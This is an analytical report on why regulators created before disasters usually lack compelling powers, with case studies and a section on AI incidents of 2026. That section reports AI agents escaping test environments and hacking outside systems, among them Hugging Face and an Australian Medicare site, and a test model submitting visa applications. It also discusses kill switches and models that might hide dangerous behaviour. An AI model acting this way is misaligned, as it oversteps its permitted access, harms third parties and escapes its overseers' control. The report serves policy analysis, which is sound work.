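Research funding may be the quickest way to strengthen the appeal. Early work on mirror biology depended on public funders in the United States, China and the European Union, and the Carnegie Endowment wants funders to promise not to support attempts to make mirror bacteria. The president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute are two of the four chairs of an international group drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Like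 the NIH guidelines, a condition on grants could take effect long before a treaty but would not cover people with private money and their own laboratories.

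## Why bodies created early usually advise and cannot compel

The groups studying mirror bacteria can publish recommendations, but none of them can order a laboratory to stop. Bodies created before a harm occurs commonly lack such powers, for four main reasons: the burden of strong powers would fall on a few companies, those companies help to design the body, nobody knows exactly what to forbid, and governments want the industry to succeed.

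### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Wilson set out the theory most fully in a 1980 book that tested capture theory against the record of real agencies. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* says that he thought capture theory misguided. A Stanford course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives an example of each type:

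| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Safety rules usually set a few organised companies against a scattered public, the same imbalance that Coffee saw in banking. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because somebody has to rouse the public on its own behalf. That is hardest before a disaster, when the people who would benefit do not know who they are. The Farmington widows could go to Washington to demand a mine safety law only after the explosion had killed their husbands.

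Theodore Lowi, another political scientist, had a rival scheme that sorts policies by how likely the government is to use coercion and how it applies that coercion (Gustavsson 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). His scheme helps explain why early bodies get created at all. A company that would fight a licensing agency may be happy with one that only tests and advises, so the advisory version passes.

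### Opponents help to design the agency

Terry Moe argued in 1989 that the groups that lose the argument over whether to create an agency still have a say in how it works. In the American system a determined minority can often block a bill, so supporters have to make concessions to it. Opponents ask for divided responsibilities, extra appeals and compulsory consultation, all of which slow an agency down. Supporters also weaken the agency by restricting it with detailed procedures, because they worry that their opponents will one day run it. Moe's main point was that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes.

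When Congress created OSHA, one of Moe's examples, it put research in a separate institute and gave appeals to a separate commission. OSHA's supporters could point to thousands of deaths at work each year. Supporters of an early regulator have less to bargain with, and may have to give up the power to compel altogether.

### Not knowing what to forbid

Legislators who do not understand a machine may write bad technical rules for it, as Congress did for steamboats in 1838. A regulator that writes the rules later avoids this problem, but it still has to justify the cost of each rule, and before anyone has died there is little harm to weigh against that cost.

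Governments also fear that a strict law will drive an industry abroad or help foreign rivals. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany both had promising AI companies.

### Passengers on private spacecraft

American spaceflight companies need a licence to launch, and the FAA can refuse one to protect people on the ground. But the FAA has had very little power to protect the people on board since Congress passed the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*. Congress wanted to give a new industry time to develop, and the statute's term for this restriction is a "learning period".

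The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* allows the FAA to restrict a design feature or operating practice only if it has "resulted in a serious or fatal injury" on a licensed or permitted flight, or contributed to an event that "posed a high risk" of one. The FAA must also describe the incident when it issues the rule. Congress has therefore made the "tombstone mentality" a legal requirement, slightly softened because the FAA can also act after a near miss.

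Passengers get some protection indirectly. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, the vehicle must have life support and fire suppression, and must complete a test flight before it carries passengers. The company must also tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

Congress originally intended the ban to last eight years. It has since changed the end date eight times, including five times between September 2023 and December 2024, once by only nine weeks. The ban now ends on January 1, 2028. The FAA will then be able to propose rules, but in 2023 it estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of consultations with industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

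One accident has met the conditions for an exception. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA could then have issued new rules but did not, and the NTSB did not recommend any.

Opinions about the ban divide much as Wilson would have expected. Every American company that flies people to space has a seat on the FAA's advisory committee, and all of them want to keep the learning period. The committee would keep it until flights are routine, which it says "could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before companies have found safer ones.

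The FAA said in 2023 that it was ready for the ban to end. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, also recommended letting it lapse after carrying out a review for Congress. RAND found no sign that the ban had helped companies agree on voluntary safety standards, which was one of the things it was meant to teach them. The FAA suspects that the lack of rules is one reason there are so few standards.

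There is still a reasonable case for the ban. The passengers are few, they volunteer, and they know the risk. None had died in the 51 missions up to May 2025. But the companies' argument for waiting is weaker than it sounds, because a few dozen flights are too few to show much about rare failures. One fatal accident in 36 suborbital launches is a rate of about 2.8%, and one more would have doubled that rate, while one fewer would have made it zero.

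Congress was much less patient about danger to bystanders, who had not agreed to any risk. If it reasoned the same way about other technologies, an early regulator would be most likely to get the power to compel where a product could harm people who never chose to use it.

### Driverless cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, before any driverless car service had opened there. A car needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. The company behind it must keep it safe and legal, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime.

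The Act was not a response to a disaster. The British government announced a review of the law in March 2018, before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona later that month. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland spent almost four years on the review, and the Act largely follows their recommendations. The government then needed more time to write the detailed rules, and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

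Wilson's scheme explains why this was politically easy. The companies wanted the law because without it nobody could be sure who was legally driving, and a commercial service would have been hard to run. The Act both opened a market and regulated it. American aviation leaders wanted federal regulation in 1926 for much the same reason.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is harder to explain this way, since many of the companies it covers did not want it. The Act was a bill before ChatGPT appeared. It now bans nine uses of AI, such as social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It also sets rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and for general-purpose models.

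The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may also "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such a request is more than advice, because ignoring it can lead to a fine.

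The Commission's AI Office began using these powers quickly, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disagreement among lawyers about whether the Act covers such incidents, including whether it applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Early laws often have this problem because their drafters have to guess where harm will occur.

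The rules for high-risk uses have gone less well. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

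The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, appeared nine days before the first of the old deadlines. Its stated reasons are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

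The same regulation added the ninth ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The regulation's preamble cites the widespread use of such systems. The EU thus postponed rules it had written in advance and, in the same law, quickly banned systems that were already hurting people.

Even so, the Act gives Europe more power over frontier AI than any other early law does. The EU already had a system for keeping unsafe products off its market, and the drafters extended it to AI. European governments also had fewer companies of their own to protect, because most of the biggest developers are American. France and Germany did have some to protect, and they resisted the Act's rules for AI models.

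### Compulsory disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose information, though both began as attempts to do more.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The state cannot order a company to hold back a model, and each company decides what goes in its plan. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

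In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own bill, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The amended law also sets up an office to oversee the developers, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

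In both states, therefore, legislators gave up the power to stop a release in order to get a law passed. Moe's theory would predict this. A company with a weak plan can obey these laws by following that plan. Compulsory disclosure is still worth having, because a state can punish a company that lies about its precautions, and the reports may supply the evidence for stronger rules.

### Testers and a scientific panel

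The British and American AI testing institutes have no powers of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament defines its job. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate.

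The UN's scientific panel on AI has even less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's main job is to write a yearly summary of the evidence, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Scientific reviews helped governments tighten the binding limits already in the Montreal Protocol, but there is no comparable treaty on AI.

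### How advice becomes power

Some advisory systems did acquire binding powers later, though the time this took varied greatly:

| Advisory stage | Binding stage | Gap | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, Britain, 1976 | Compulsory notification, 1978 | 2 years | An existing workplace safety law |
| Committee on the Safety of Drugs, Britain, 1964 | Medicines Act, 1968 | 4 years | Thalidomide |
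| Voluntary Licensing Authority, Britain, 1985 | HFEA, 1991 | 6 years | The threat of a ban |
| Voluntary gene oversight, Australia, 1970s | Gene Technology Regulator, 2001 | About 25 years | Companies that needed public trust |
| Bureau of Mines, US, 1910 | Right to inspect, 1941 | 31 years | Further explosions |
| NIH committee on DNA, US, 1974 | None | – | Fears faded |
| NTSB, US, 1967 | None | – | Congress wanted an independent investigator |

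Having a voluntary body already running was not enough to produce a binding regulator, since the last two bodies are still advisory. It mainly saves time once something else has created support for a law, because the staff and draft rules already exist. A voluntary body can also become an excuse to delay binding rules. Spaceflight companies have cited their unfinished voluntary standards in this way for years.

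Where there had been no disaster, the threat of a ban was the most effective of these pressures, because it made embryo researchers ask for regulation themselves. A milder threat, of something more awkward than a single national law, helped persuade DuPont to support international limits on CFCs. AI companies that face different rules in each American state may likewise come to prefer a federal regulator, though they could also lobby for a federal law that overrides the state rules and puts little in their place.

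An agency can use its spending to enforce standards without any new law. The NIH could enforce its DNA guidelines because it paid for the research, and NASA has similar influence over spacecraft. Companies that want to carry its astronauts must show that the estimated chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. SpaceX flies private passengers in the same type of capsule it uses for NASA, so those passengers benefit from a standard the FAA could not have imposed. Governments that buy AI models could set conditions in the same way, but a company with enough other customers could refuse the contract.

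Control over market access is stronger, and it explains why CAISI briefly became so important in 2026. Anthropic agreed to government testing to free its models from the Commerce Department's export controls. CAISI's legal powers had not changed, but it belonged to a department that could block a product, whereas Britain's institute has no partner with that power.

### How strong the tendency is

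The treaties, laws and bodies for Antarctica, outer space, the seabed, embryos, genes, driverless cars and AI provide 17 early cases. Five gave somebody the legal power to stop an activity: the International Seabed Authority, the HFEA, Australia's Gene Technology Regulator, the Automated Vehicles Act and the EU's AI Act. The 12 that gave nobody this power are the treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the Moon, Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority and Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, the NIH committee, Canada's fertility agency, the two state AI laws, the two testing institutes and the UN panel. The FAA's spaceflight powers fit neither group.

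Twelve out of 17 is about 70%, but these cases are not independent. New York modelled its final law on California's, Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week, and the Voluntary Licensing Authority led to the HFEA. Counting each of these pairs once leaves nine out of 14. The cases are not a random sample either, and several are hard to classify. For example, the NIH could punish a university by withdrawing its grants, and a driverless car had already killed someone abroad.

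Institutций created after disasters can be weak too. The steamboat Act of 1838, the Bureau of Mines and the Chemical Safety Board all followed many deaths, and all three started out weak. Weak powers still seem more common when there has been no disaster, but the difference is probably smaller than a list of famous regulators would suggest.

Where a body is created may matter as much as when. Apart from the Seabed Authority, all the early bodies and laws with the power to stop an activity come from Britain, Australia or the EU. This fits Moe's account, since a British government with a majority in Parliament has less need to make concessions to its opponents than a US president does. The United States has also passed binding laws early, including the 1984 law that created launch licences, but the launch industry had wanted to deal with one agency instead of several.

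## What the AI incidents of 2026 have produced

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) got into outside systems without permission. In the best-known cases, OpenAI's models got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government website. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the incidents were closer to shocks without casualties than to disasters. By early December, Australia had announced a regulator, six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, and members of Congress had drafted several bills. Neither Australia nor the United States had passed a national law in response.

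### Breaches that became known late

On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and later apologised for the breach and the slow response. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the information has since become public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the incident was unacceptable but its direct effects were minor.

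Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced in mid-July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to combine one of OpenAI's GPT models with another that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the company had been measuring how well its models could hack by prompting them to attempt complex attacks, and a model then broke out of the test environment.

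Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

The public often depended on developers to find out about the AI incidents, whereas a plane crash is public knowledge within hours. The Medicare breach happened about a month before the Hugging Face announcement, but Australia didn't learn of it until roughly two months after the announcement. Legislators who wrote bills in July were therefore reacting to only part of the summer's events. Once the incidents were known, there was little argument about blame because OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused them.

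### The September alarm

The incidents were only one reason that concern grew sharply in September. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

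Congress reacted quickly. In a post titled *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the Democratic senator Adam Schiff cited the week's warnings from experts and the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

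On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The coalition cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts as reasons. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

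This makes it hard to say whether the incidents or the resignations mattered more, and they probably strengthened each other. An agent that copies figures from a statistics website is easy to dismiss as a curiosity, but less so when people leaving the companies warn that worse is coming. In Slovic's terms, the resignations raised the signal value of incidents that had done little damage.

### An accord without legal force

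The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

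1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and the influence of the incidents is easiest to see there. But the accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

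Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting, on October 15. The members adopted a charter that gave them until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

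The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The warning has some force even without a new law, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it could push a model off the market. But it is a poor substitute for a reporting law, because a company cannot know in advance what it has to report, how quickly, or what will happen if it does not.

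The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

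The auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire them, which resembles the use of fee-paid inspectors under the Steamboat Act of 1838. Reputation may do more to keep an AI auditor honest than it did for a boiler inspector in a distant port. But if an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the accord gives nobody the power to make the company fix them.

### Australia's planned regulator

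Australia's government ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review after learning of the Medicare breach. On November 10 it published the review's 18 recommendations, said it had accepted all of them and begun to carry them out, and announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The announcement came less than five months after the breach and at most ten weeks after OpenAI told the government about it.

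The regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a company could face penalties for refusing independent checks of its models. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments.

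The review also dealt with a gap in criminal law. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI meant an agent to enter the website. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider such changes but has not promised to make them.

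Much of the plan is still undefined:

- *Penalties.* The government has promised "significant" ones but has not given amounts.
- *Coverage.* Official documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which a law would have to turn into a test that companies and courts can apply.
- *Reporting.* "Rapidly" could mean hours or weeks.
- *Staff.* The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from.

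The government has also kept the full review secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. So outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations fit what went wrong.

### The bills in Congress

House members introduced two relevant bills on July 23, days after the Hugging Face announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that the secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a company to use this ability. Fines could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that ignored a shutdown order. The federal cybersecurity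 agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was broader. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report critical safety incidents. According to the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), reportable incidents would include loss of control over a model and any unauthorised access to its weights. California's law does not treat stolen weights as a critical incident until the theft has caused harm, so the bill would provide earlier warning.

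*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The MONITOR Act is Schiff's, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

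| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Standards | Set by the government | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
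| Republican sponsor | Yes | No | Not formally |

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE goes furthest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

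The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. The July version of FRONTIER set shorter deadlines, with 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues includes no start date for MONITOR.

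Eighteen months is not unusually slow for a new regulator, since the European Commission did not get its powers over general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act took effect. The 1958 aviation agency started much sooner because it took over an existing organisation, but CAISI is much too small to be the basis for a new regulator. The emergency power would cover part of the delay, but the secretary would be deciding which models were dangerous without the standards or inspectors that the rest of the law is supposed to provide.

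AI companies are also trying to shape the legislation that passes, as Moe would have expected. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

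### Law, announcements and proposals

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Proposed | None yet |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23, later revised | Proposed | None yet |
| White House accord | September 29 | Signed, with deadlines from December 31 | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | At work | Has made no rules |
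| Australian regulator | November 10 | Announced | None yet |
| SAFE AI Act | December 2 | Discussion draft | None yet |
| MONITOR Act | December 3 | Proposed | None yet |

The binding rules that apply to these companies come from the EU and from US states. The EU already had the AI Act, which let it open an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents by October, while the US federal government and the Australian government were still deciding what their own laws should be. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

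The American bills also have very little time left. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, which should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Ideas older than the incidents

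The largest American proposal came before the incidents, which is evidence against the incidents having caused these proposals. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, two weeks before the Medicare breach and about six weeks before the Hugging Face announcement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

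FRONTIER is a reworked part of that draft and came seven weeks after it, which the post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. The sponsors spent those weeks collecting comments, according to Capitol Releases. The Hugging Face attack became public only near the end of that period, so it may have helped them find support but cannot explain most of what they wrote.

Other ideas are older still. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR's licensing system would put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. That practice grew out of the Mythos alarm. Australia also had a plan it could return to. Its government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI in September 2024, then dropped them in December 2025 in favour of existing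 laws and the new safety institute.

The incidents more plausibly explain some of the proposals' content. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) justifies the SAFE AI Act partly by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is what happened to Hugging Face and the Medicare website. Australia's proposed offence addresses the same problem through criminal law. These provisions resemble the 1938 new-drug clause that followed the elixir deaths.

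The American proposals also came to override fewer state laws. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this provision made it harmful overall. FRONTIER narrowed the override in July, and the December bills leave stronger state laws in place. The incidents may have contributed to these changes, but so may the comments on the June draft and the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

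### Whether the remedies fit

Like the effectiveness test that Congress adopted after thalidomide, some of the new proposals would not have prevented the events behind them. MONITOR, for example, would require approval before a company releases a model, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test and partly from an unreleased model, and Anthropic's four cases also began in test environments.

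SAFE would come closer, because the government would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. But OpenAI's model escaped during a test. More tests of hacking ability will create more chances for this kind of accident unless the rules also cover how securely companies run the tests. The government-set standards in SAFE could cover test security, and so could Australia's, which are meant to apply at every stage of development.

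A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the harm in time to use it. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, far too late to order anyone to stop an agent. The switch would be more useful against a model that kept causing harm for days. That danger is much more serious than the summer's incidents, but they make it easier to imagine.

Of the proposed measures, compulsory reporting best addresses what is known about the incidents. Earlier reports could have warned other companies and governments that agents were escaping from tests, though they would not have prevented the first breach. Reporting is also relatively cheap, and FRONTIER, SAFE and the Australian plan all include it. The White House wants it too, so it seems the part of the package most likely to become law.

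### Why Australia and the United States differed

Albanese responded to the incidents by promising compulsory standards, while Trump asked companies to police themselves. The most likely reason for the difference is that Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so strict rules there would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, as the EU's rules mostly do. In the United States they would fall on some of the country's most valuable companies, which the administration wants to keep ahead of China's.

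The victims also differed. Hugging Face is a private company in the same industry as its attacker. In Australia, the agent entered a government website that carried the name of the national health scheme, and a foreign company then kept quiet about it for months. Albanese therefore had a grievance he could state without a technical explanation.

Australia is also used to regulating technology early. It has had a licensing system for gene technology since 2001 and an online safety commissioner since 2015, and since December 2025 it has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. But it already had these habits, and lacked a local industry, when the government dropped its compulsory AI safeguards that same month. These factors can explain why Australia was receptive to regulation in November 2026, but not why it changed its mind within a year. The breach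 is the obvious candidate, although Mythos and the warnings from American researchers came in the same period.

Australia and the United States differ less than they seem to. Australia has announced a regulator, while members of the US Congress have published detailed bills, one of which would let officials limit how fast AI advances. The US government has already forced a model off the market, which Australia has never done. The clearest difference is between the two leaders. Albanese's party has a majority in the lower house and needs other parties' votes only in the Senate, so a promise from him is more likely to become law than a bill the US president may veto.

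Even a strict Australian law would have limited reach. The standards would bind companies that want to operate in Australia, but an agent in an American test environment can attack an Australian website even if its developer sells nothing in Australia. The proposed offence could cover this, but the evidence would be on a company's servers in the United States, and Australian prosecutors would probably need American help to get it.

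## Governing AI if no usable warning comes first

The AI incidents of 2026 were warnings that alarmed governments without killing anyone. A much more dangerous model could still arrive before the next warning, or before governments have finished acting on these. The likelihood of this depends on how often usable warnings come, how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, and how long it takes to set up a regulator.

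### A race between warning and danger

A simple model shows how these three things combine. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

- Usable warnings arrive at random, at an average rate of *w* a year. A warning is usable if it persuades enough legislators and officials to start setting up a regulator.
- A dangerous capability also arrives at random, at a rate of *d* a year and independently of the warnings.
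- The regulator needs a lead time of *L* years after the first usable warning.

The chance that the regulator is ready before the danger arrives is then:

*w* / (*w* + *d*) × *e*^(−*dL*)

The fraction is the chance that a usable warning comes before the danger. It is 60% if warnings come every two years on average (*w* = 0.5) and the danger takes three years on average (*d* = 1/3). The rest of the formula, where *e* is a constant of about 2.718, is the chance that the danger then takes at least another *L* years to arrive. That chance is 43% for a lead time of 2.5 years, the time the US took to get from the Grand Canyon collision to a working aviation agency. Multiplying the two gives about a 26% chance of a usable warning at least 2.5 years before the danger. If the lead time is six months, the chance rises to about 51%.

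If only half of the warnings persuade anyone, *w* falls to 0.25. The chance of being ready drops to 19% with the slow regulator and 36% with the fast one.

Each part of the formula also limits the result. A regulator that takes 2.5 years to start work can't do better than 43%, however many warnings come, and even one that could start instantly can't do better than 60% unless usable warnings become more frequent.

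The formula assumes that the danger is equally likely in any month, but AI is improving, so the risk is probably rising and a late warning would leave less time than the formula implies. It also assumes that warnings and dangers are independent, but the same technical advances produce both. A warning is more likely to come first if weaker models misbehave visibly before stronger ones do, and less likely if the most dangerous models are also the best at hiding what they are doing.

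Even a regulator that is ready can fail, and lead times also vary. The Commerce Department needed no new law to act against Anthropic in June 2026, and Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled its two models within hours of the order.

Finally, the usable warning may already have come. If the summer of 2026 counts as one, the fraction no longer applies and the chance depends only on the lead time. For the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, counted from the day it became law, the chance would be 61%.

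### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

People who worry about AI disagree about *w* more than they disagree about the need for rules. *Will there be warning shots?*, an accompaniment to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the systems that matter most will give no clear warning. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first and let people shut it down. It also argues that damage does not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

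On this view, a weaker AI might well cause a disaster, but people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

Engineers may not learn much from the disaster either. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can't yet diagnose a model's behaviour in that detail, so they mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

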